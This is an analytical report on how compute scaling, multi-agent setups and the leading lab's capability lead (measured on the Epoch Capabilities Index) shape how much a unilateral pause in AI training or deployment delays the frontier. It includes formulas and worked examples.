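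| Benchmark | Gain from exceeding the usual token budget | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 11.7 points, from 1 to 10 million tokens | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points, from 64,000 to 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points, from 7.3 to 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
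| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 points, from 16 to 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 points, from 16,000 to 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is right, so the column shows the score a lab could get with a perfect checker. Such a checker is realistic for software with good tests, but much less so for medical advice.

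Each attempt also needs enough tokens to make useful progress. Ten attempts did better than one once they had a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored lower on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, even with the perfect checker, though the test included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so that result could easily change.

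The point at which longer attempts stop helping also varies widely between tasks. Models repeated themselves before they ran out of tokens in more than 90% of unsolved attempts at FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so a larger budget alone wouldn't have helped much. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Several agents on one problem

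Agents can also read each other's work, divide a task or argue about the answer. Whether this beats a single agent using the same amount of compute depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, each with the same tools and compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

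The teams split a fixed number of tokens, so each agent had fewer to reason with. They also amplified errors, 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to reduce the score. Most of the single-attempt scores in the table above exceed that threshold, although it comes from older models and different tests. The threshold is also a rough guide because the researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

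There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has read and thought, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from that material. Then

information about *Y* in *M* ≤ information about *Y* in *C*

because a summary can't contain more about the answer than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to argue that a single agent should match or beat a team if both have the same number of thinking tokens. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, against five kinds of team. A single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a debate between agents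 38.0%.

The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it has read. Models often overlook facts in a long text, so a team may do better if each member reads only a short part of it. Members can also add information if each has evidence the others lack. Neither advantage exists when every agent gets the same short question.

Many studies that report gains from teams compare them with one quick answer, which uses far less computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to correct for this. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also give several answers and vote. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget.

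In one of the nine studies, a debate between five agents scored 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

Discussion also becomes expensive as the team grows. If *K* agents debate for *R* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

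*K* × *R* + (*R* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *s*

separate answers, where *s* is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With two rounds and *s* at one half, five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, and 50 agents use as many as 1,325. Ten times as many agents therefore cost 66 times as much. Large teams need a structure in which most members don't read each other's work, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that such structure can keep the overhead under control.

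Some comparisons favour using several copies of a model over one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions with up to 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0%. The best method, at 71.4%, was a mixture of agents, in which several copies answer and later copies combine their answers. Voting stopped improving at about ten answers and debate at about four agents.

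Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite ranking of voting and debate on questions from the same exam. He matched tokens, while Wunderlich's team matched estimated running time, and the two studies used different models. With 1,000 questions, a gap of one or two points could also be due to chance. Both results suggest that on short questions, how agents communicate matters much less than how much computation they use, and that 20 times the computation adds only a few points.

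### Matching the choice to the task

Many small streams make the most sense when the work divides into separate parts or when a quick test can identify a good result, such as searching for bugs across a large program, trying thousands of versions of a piece of code, or answering unrelated questions. The small model must have some chance of success on each part. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation raised scores by about nine points on hard questions but only two on easy ones, where there was little left to gain. Even so, the score on hard questions rose only from 8.4% to 17.4%. A larger model sometimes needed less computation to get a better score than many attempts by an 8-billion-parameter one.

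A few large instances work better when a task depends on a single difficult step, because adding more instances doesn't help if they all miss the key idea. They also suit work that has to stay consistent, such as designing a system whose parts all depend on each other. Splitting such a job means each instance has to rely on summaries of the others' work, and somebody has to fix the contradictions.

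However, a long task doesn't necessarily need a large model. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps would make about 100 in a million, but *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without errors by giving each step to a separate call of the model. This works when somebody can specify each step in advance, so that each call needs to know little about earlier steps, but that is rarely possible in research.

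### How much extra workers speed up AI research

The most important case for forecasts of AI progress is a lab whose models can do all the work of its researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such a lab could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, and that progress would become much faster. Critics reply that the lab would still have a limited number of chips for experiments.

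*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question through three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Similar to a leading lab today | Equal to the world's best |
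| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab with 200,000 AI researchers that work at 50 times human speed. Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has the same computing power as NormalCorp but less labour, to achieve far less. The post's rough guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. If having less labour slows progress this much, having far more should speed it up by a similar amount. On that basis, its estimate is that AutomatedCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and most likely about 20 times.

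The argument already includes a penalty for parallel work. SlowCorp has a fifth as many workers as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, each difference changes effort by a factor of about three.

Commenters on the post doubt that the two steps are comparable. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary pretraining run in a week. It would do badly partly because labs have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. Labs that had always had SlowCorp's ratio would have developed different methods and might do much better. SlowCorp's poor performance therefore wouldn't be due to a shortage of labour alone, and the comparison exaggerates what extra labour could achieve. The author replies that the computing power used for AI research grew by seven orders of magnitude in 12 years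 and remained useful, so the current ratio isn't special. But that growth was gradual, so the field had time to adapt.

Another objection is that some ideas work only in large models. If researchers have to test them near the size of the final model, progress is limited by the number of large experiments the lab can run, and extra researchers can't increase that number. The author suggests that the lab could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. The author estimates that this might mean giving up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of progress in methods.

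People who run such experiments also expect computing power to be the main limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading labs to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. One said their lab already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Some thought AI researchers could get much more out of each experiment by choosing better ones, avoiding subtle bugs and stopping failures early, while others thought labs already did this well.

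Interviews with five people in March 2024, found through the interviewers' own contacts, are weak evidence. But the interviewees' range overlaps with the estimate of 10 to 20 from the other side of the dispute. If progress grows as a power of labour, a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies an exponent between 0.1 and 0.44. Ten times as many workers would then make progress 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast. The exponent for extra copies alone is probably lower, since the 900-fold increase also includes faster thinking.

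The interviewers also assumed that the lab had enough chips for the AI workers on top of its usual supply. A real lab has to take those chips from experiments. *Slow corporations* does account for this. Its AI researchers use about 10 H100s each, or 2 million of the company's 10 million. To get that figure, it assumes that a copy 50 times as fast needs only 50 times the GPUs. On real hardware, the number of GPUs needed usually rises faster than the speed, although about a factor of three of the 50 comes from working around the clock rather than from running faster.

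If experiments are the main limit on research, a lab gains little by using its chips to run more copies of a small model. It would do better to run fewer copies of a model that is good at choosing experiments, and use the remaining chips to run those experiments. If labour is the main limit, the case for many copies is stronger, but only until they start repeating each other's work.

Trammell proposes to measure this directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could repeat the test with fewer copies of a larger model on the same number of GPUs, which would show how much more productive each copy has to be to make up for there being fewer copies.

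## Measuring how far ahead the leading lab is

The delay from a pause depends partly on how many months ahead the pausing lab is. Benchmarks measure capability, not time, so estimating this lead requires a common scale of capability and the speed at which labs move up it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor scale. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale, using results from models tested on both older and newer benchmarks to link them.

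For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which can be written as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *d*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores.

The index's units are arbitrary, but a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time.

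### From points to months

The conversion is a division:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI, and the best model from any other lab scored 165. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 2-point lead amounts to 1.7 months of progress. Based on the rough match between ECI scores and METR's measure of task length, GPT-6 Astra could also handle tasks about a third longer than the runner-up could.

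The lead in months depends on the rate used. Epoch AI puts the rise at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At 8 points a year, the same gap would equal three months.

A lead in months depends on the follower's rate of improvement, which can differ from the frontier's. Meta's best score rose from 152.6 in April 2026 to 155.2 in August, or about 8 points a year. In August it was 7.3 points below the top score, a gap that would take six months to close at the frontier's rate but 11 months at Meta's. Four months is too short to measure a lab's rate well, so the frontier's rate is a better default for labs that have kept up so far.

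The scores also have wide error margins. For recent top models, Epoch's 90% intervals extend about 3 points either way. If the errors were independent, the gap between two models would be uncertain by about 4 points, or 3.6 months, either way. With a 2-point gap, the apparent leader could then be anywhere from five months ahead to two months behind. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors affect both models in the same way.

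Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and tests, and this can change the leader. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, although neither model had changed.

### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

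Labs often replace their own top model, so this does not mean that the typical lead is seven weeks. In Epoch's September data, only nine of the 17 changes put a different lab on top. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model, and it held first place for three stretches of six to seven months each.

The time another lab took to reach a leading model's score is more relevant to estimating the delay from a pause. The table shows these times, calculated from the same data.

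| Leading model | ECI | First model from another lab to reach that score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), April 2026 | 126 |
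| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 2026 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 2026 | 47 |

The median wait is about 100 days, but two of the longer waits depend on tiny score differences. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days. Counting those as matches lowers the median to 70 days. A leading lab has therefore usually had two to three months after releasing a model before another lab matched it, and less time than that remains if a pause begins some weeks after the release.

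### The ranking in late 2026

By late November 2026, the top ECI score was 173, according to Epoch AI's model comparison page *GPT-5.2*. Epoch's trend line gives 168.6 for that week, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. The frontier was therefore about four months ahead of the trend, but still within that interval. If the faster pace lasts, each ECI point will correspond to less time.

Another ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, combines nine evaluations and shows the top labs close together. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported index scores of 59 for Google's Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra.

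Google has since added a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives its score as 61, which put it third overall, just behind larger and slower models. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports a comparison in which Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. On a different ranking, the Vals Index, Neon scored 70.9%, Opus 70.1% and Sol 66.1%. The order is the same, but here Neon and Opus are almost level and Sol is well behind.

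Dividing these gaps by 14 points a year would be wrong, because each index has its own scale. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, but they were 8 points apart on the new version. Converting a lead on this index into time requires a rate of progress measured on the same version, and the new version has only a few weeks of data so far.

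### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year.

The two figures differ because Epoch compared dates instead of dividing. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of Epoch's resampled data. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher than the older leader, the lag rose to six months. So an open model might have caught up after four months and probably had after six.

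Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, measured by release date, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a similar estimate from Amodei, that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The best open models in early 2026 were all Chinese, so the three-month difference between the estimates for open models and Chinese models doesn't mean that open models are ahead. The estimates differ because they cover different periods and use different tests for catching up.

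The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. American models had passed that score in March, so K3 was a little over four months behind. After Astra's release in September, K3 was almost 10 points, or eight months, behind. An average over a year or more is more reliable than a figure taken just after either side releases a model.

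These estimates probably understate the lag, because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. The new version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark uses more tasks that are secret or deliberately ambiguous. The Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny reports in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. In the newspaper's view, the new tests also suit expensive American models, so the fall doesn't prove that the old scores were inflated.

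### Models that nobody outside the lab can test

Epoch dates a model by its release and needs at least four benchmark results to score it. A finished model that a lab keeps to itself therefore doesn't count towards the lab's position. Correcting for this takes one more step:

real lead = lead by release date + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose lab A finishes a model in February and releases it in June, while lab B finishes an equally capable one in July and releases it in August. Lab A is five months ahead, although the releases are only two months apart.

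OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that this difference adds two months to the American lead over China, making it nine months.

Between American labs, the correction can lengthen or shorten the lead. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best released model, a gap equivalent to five months. But Anthropic had been withholding Mythos since February, so OpenAI's lead was probably shorter, and Anthropic may have been ahead. The same uncertainty applies to any ranking of released models, and an outsider can reduce it only by learning when each lab finished its models.

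Restricted releases make the release date more ambiguous. Google offered Carbon to cyber defenders first and planned wider access later. The earlier date is better for measuring a capability lead, and the later date for measuring a commercial lead.

### Saturated tests and uneven abilities

The S-shaped curve explains why easy tests hide a lead. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model at 150 gets 50% and one at 152 gets 60%, a clear difference. Models at 170 and 172 get 98.2% and 98.8%, and a test with 50 questions can't reliably distinguish them. This has started to happen at the top of the ECI, where the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems is now 100%. The index then depends on the few tests that are still hard enough, and its error margins grow until Epoch adds new hard tests.

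A general score also hides differences between fields. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model with a general score of 155 can perform in mathematics like a typical model with a general score of 160. When Carbon topped Artificial Analysis' index in October, it came first in only four of the nine evaluations. Opus 5.5 beat it at programming, and models including Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat it at knowledge work.

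The best field to measure depends on the purpose of the estimate. Programming and research skills matter most for estimating how soon a follower could automate its own research, and a lab can lead in those without having the top general score. Hacking skills matter more if the pause is over hacking risks.

### A lead in chips

A lab may also have an advantage that doesn't show in its finished models yet. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. The institute calculates from the past relation between computing power and capability that this difference alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

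The result is easy to check roughly. If labs' computing power grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. The lead is then

log 16 ÷ log 12 = 1.1 years

or about 13 months. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year instead, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lead is only nine months.

The measured lag of seven months is shorter than either figure, partly because Chinese labs can progress faster by following American ones. The lag could grow as American labs start using new chips. Chips installed this autumn may not affect a released model until well into next year, so comparing today's models is a poor guide to which lab will be ahead by then. But a lead in chips is weaker evidence than a lead in models, since a lab may use the extra chips to serve customers.

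### How to report a lead

A useful estimate of the lead specifies the follower, the date, the measure and whether it includes unreleased models. For September 2026, one could write, "On released models, OpenAI was 2 ECI points ahead of the next lab, or about two months at 14 points a year, with zero to five months plausible." The lower end of the range allows for a tie or a wrong ranking, and the upper end covers the error in the scores and most of the past waits in the table. The range doesn't cover a large difference between the labs' unreleased models, which could reverse the order.

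The range should be wider for a whole group of followers. The best guess for open-weight models is a lag of about six months (plausibly 4 to 12), because correcting for tuning to public tests could nearly double the measured lag. For Chinese labs, the best guess is about nine months (plausibly 6 to 12), including unreleased models.

Delay estimates based on these figures should use the whole range. The September scores are consistent with a lead of either one month or two, and a six-week pause would be longer than only the one-month lead.

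## Calculating how much a pause delays

A pause by the leading lab can delay the frontier by at most the lab's lead over the runner-up, because the runner-up will eventually reach the same point anyway. Within that limit, the delay depends on what the lab stops doing and how much of the lost time it makes up.

### What a lab can halt

A lab can halt four activities: pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release. Anthropic alone halted three of them in 2026. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model, delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and withheld new models from the general public.

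Postponing pretraining delays the next generation of models. The lab can still improve the current generation through reinforcement learning, so the effect on capability may not show for months. Halting reinforcement learning immediately slows improvement of the current generation, but usually doesn't stop it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold in August.

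Halting internal use of models slows capability progress to the extent that the models do the research. Such a halt often covers only some uses. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual workloads resume after checking them. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new frontier models exempts work on alignment, security and safety, according to Tech Trenches.

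Halting a model's release mainly delays access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Neither measure stopped training. AI Impacts notes that a lab that learns from training rather than from deployment can keep learning how to make more powerful models. A long halt could eventually slow capability gains, because the lab loses revenue and data on how people use its models.

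Some AI development can continue even during a strict pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Companies could still make inference more efficient and stockpile training data for later. To stop them from paying another firm to generate data, the project would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

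A halt causes no delay if the lab wouldn't have been ready to do the work during that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, makes this point about an open letter that asked companies to pause for six months. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. A pause should therefore be measured by how much later the halted work happens because of it. Moving pretraining from November to January is a six-week pause only if everything else was ready in November.

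### Whether the lab catches up

AI Impacts describes two extreme models of what happens when a lab resumes work after a pause. In one, progress restarts at the old rate, so a lab that paused for six weeks stays six weeks behind where it would have been. In the other, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and the lab returns to it. The catch-up share, *r*, is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. AI Impacts expects the truth to be between the two but doesn't know where.

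The delay from a pause depends heavily on how much of a model's ability comes from computing power alone. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same computing power. If it would have been only slightly weaker, a lab that resumes with more chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the lab also needs the methods that researchers would have developed during the pause.

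The growth rates used earlier for the American lead in chips, fourfold a year from computing power and threefold from better methods, give a rough idea of the split. Computing power accounts for

log 4 ÷ log 12 = 56%

of progress. A lab whose chips kept arriving during a halt, but whose methods stood still, would then regain 56% of the lost time. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, it would regain only 38%.

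To regain that much, the lab must use all its new chips well as soon as it resumes. AI Impacts doubts that labs can jump to much larger training runs so easily, because a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one a tenth as large a year earlier. However, methods usually keep improving. According to UA.News, Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing small-scale research to offset some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

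A pause can also weaken the lab. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, supply data and speed up research. AI Impacts argues that these feedback loops make the lab less likely to catch up fully. It also doubts that people who normally work on scaling up training can easily switch to improving methods, some of which only help at large scale.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up to their old trend after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause imposed from outside, followed by a burst of growth that returned to the old trend. The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, but engines kept improving. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963. The record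 rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and then it stopped rising again. On this evidence, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban than catch up.

That conclusion applies better to long bans on a whole industry than to a short pause by one lab. Its explanations are that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and talented people leave the field, and that suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer stops buying. A lab that pauses for six weeks can resume when it likes, and chipmakers still sell to its competitors. Its catch-up share is probably higher than the historical cases suggest, although those cases don't provide a number.

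### A formula for the delay

The model below is this report's own and does not come from published work. Let *P* be the length of the pause, *r* the catch-up share, and *L* the lead, meaning how much later than the leader the runner-up would reach the target capability if nobody paused.

Suppose the leader is due to reach the target at time *T*. The pause costs it *P*, but it regains *rP*, so it arrives at *T* + *P*(1 − *r*). The runner-up still arrives at *T* + *L*. The frontier reaches the target when the first of them does, so

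frontier's delay = the smaller of *P*(1 − *r*) and *L*

If a lab pauses for six weeks and later makes up a third of that time, it loses four weeks. If its lead was eight weeks, it still arrives first, and the frontier is also delayed by four weeks. If its lead was two weeks, the runner-up arrives first, and the frontier is delayed by only two weeks.

A reasonable guess is that a lab regains a third of the time lost to a short pause. Suppose a six-week pause postpones a training run that would have taken 90 days. If the lab's computing power grows fourfold a year, it has about 17% more after the pause, so the run takes 77 days. The lab regains 13 of the 42 days, or a little under a third. This assumes that the lab can put all the new chips into the run and that they arrive steadily, though in practice they tend to come in large batches.

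Catch-up hardly matters when a lab with a short lead pauses for a long time. If the lead is two months and the runner-up doesn't depend on the leader, a one-year pause delays the frontier by two months. The lab would have to regain more than ten of the twelve months to shorten that delay.

Each added week of pause delays the frontier further until the pause reaches *L* ÷ (1 − *r*). For a lead of eight weeks and a catch-up share of a third, that is 12 weeks. After that, the frontier moves on while the lab falls further behind. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", but this is true only of pauses longer than that limit.

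Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" based on the same reasoning. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. But nobody knows how long the lead is or when the pause should start, so supporters advise caution about both.

Using an average lead in the formula overstates the expected delay. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be two weeks or eight, and the pause sets the lab back four weeks. The delay is then two weeks or four, an average of three, but putting the average lead of five weeks into the formula gives four. It is safer to work out the delay for each plausible lead and average the results. Some of those leads may be negative, and if the pausing lab isn't ahead, the frontier loses no time, as long as the other labs keep their speed.

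The formula also works for public access, if *P* is the time a lab holds back a model and *L* is its lead by release date.

### What the runner-up loses and gains

If the runner-up relies on the leader's outputs and methods, it slows down when the leader pauses. Let *d* be the number of weeks it loses for each week of the leader's pause, so *d* is 0 for a fully independent lab and 0.25 for one that loses a quarter of a week.

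The runner-up may also benefit from the pause. The leader might give up chips it had on order, its researchers might leave and its customers might switch. Let *e* be the time that the runner-up gains from all of this. It then arrives at *T* + *L* + *dP* − *e*, and

frontier's delay = the smaller of *P*(1 − *r*) and *L* + *dP* − *e*

The table shows the result for a one-year halt with a two-month lead and no catch-up.

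| Dependence, *d* | Time gained, *e* | Frontier's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 months |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 months |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 0 | 3 months | 1 month sooner |

In the last row, the pause speeds up the frontier because the runner-up gains more than the leader's whole lead. That could happen in a long pause if the leader cancelled its chip orders and its staff left. A short pause is much less likely to have this effect, since the lab usually keeps its chips and staff. Axios reports that when Anthropic paused some training in the summer, it moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. But its product teams also paused work on new features, which could send some customers to competitors.

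Dependence matters more in longer pauses because *d* multiplies *P*. If the leader starts eight weeks ahead and regains a third of the paused time, and the runner-up gains nothing, a *d* of 0.25 raises the longest useful pause from 12 weeks to 19. If *r* and *d* add up to 1 or more, the leader never loses its place, however long it pauses. That result shouldn't be taken literally, since neither share is likely to stay constant over several years.

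### Work for the idle chips

The AI Futures Project says a lab that halts training can use the freed chips to serve customers, which earns money, or to do safety research. The lab can also run more AI workers on improving future models, which raises *r*.

Suppose the lab doubles its number of research agents during a six-week pause. With the exponent of 0.1 to 0.44 inferred earlier from interviews with lab researchers, the doubling makes research 7% to 36% faster. If computing power accounts for 56% of progress and methods for the other 44%, *r* rises by 3 to 16 percentage points. The lab then regains about one day to one week of the six-week pause.

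Using the chips to run experiments might recover more time, because those researchers thought a lack of chips for experiments limited their progress more than a lack of labour did. The chips could also generate training data for the postponed run. The AI Futures Project treats stockpiled data as a loophole because it could help a company train faster later.

How much of this is possible depends on what the pause covers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days and included internal inference with its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. The idle chips therefore couldn't run AI workers based on those models during the halt. A lab that postpones only pretraining can still run such workers.

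A lab that pauses for safety reasons may forgo some of the catch-up. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and compliance teams, and is moving more than 100 others. If they stay there after the pause, the lab's capability work may also resume at a slower pace.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula is least reliable when models do much of the work of building their successors, because a lab that gets its next model four weeks late also gets that model's help with research four weeks late. According to WPXI, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributes much of the increase to help from AI.

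If the lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a four-week delay stays at four weeks, because the lab goes through the same steps at the same speeds, just four weeks later. But the capability it is missing at any given date grows as the lab speeds up. Suppose the lab gains 14 ECI points a year now and its speed doubles over the next year. Being four weeks late puts it 1.1 points below its original path at first and 2.1 points below a year later.

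The delay grows over time if the pause leaves the lab permanently slower, for instance because it has lost revenue or researchers. At 90% of its original speed, the lab takes almost 58 weeks to do what would have been a year's work. If it had already lost four weeks, it would finish that work almost ten weeks late. For a six-week pause, *r* would then be about −0.6, and it would keep falling.

Faster research can also widen the lead if only the leader speeds up. If both labs follow the same accelerating path, the time between them stays the same. Suppose the runner-up is two months behind and the leader starts moving twice as fast as the runner-up. A target six months away for the leader is then 14 months away for the runner-up, so *L* for that target is eight months. A long pause could therefore delay the frontier by eight months, although today's measured lead is two.

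Internal use becomes much more important in this situation. If AI help makes research *m* times as fast, stopping all of it for a period *P* costs

*P* × (1 − 1 ÷ *m*)

At an *m* of 2, six weeks without AI help delays research by three weeks. Anthropic's 14-day rule causes a much shorter delay because the lab can keep using its older models. If those models double the speed of research and the new model would raise it to 2.5 times, the lab runs at 80% of its potential speed and loses 2.8 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would delay research by 12 to 18 days. These delays recur with every new frontier model, whereas postponing a training run delays research only once.

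### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most of the AI Futures Project's proposals would slow companies down for a long time. The formula also applies to a slowdown if *P* is its duration multiplied by the share of speed lost. A year at half speed counts as a six-month pause.

One proposal would let companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI help doubles the speed of research every year, research with nine-month-old models would run at 2^(−0.75), or 59%, of its speed with new ones. A year under the rule would delay research as much as a pause of about five months. That probably overstates the effect today, since METR attributes much, but not all, of the doubling to AI.

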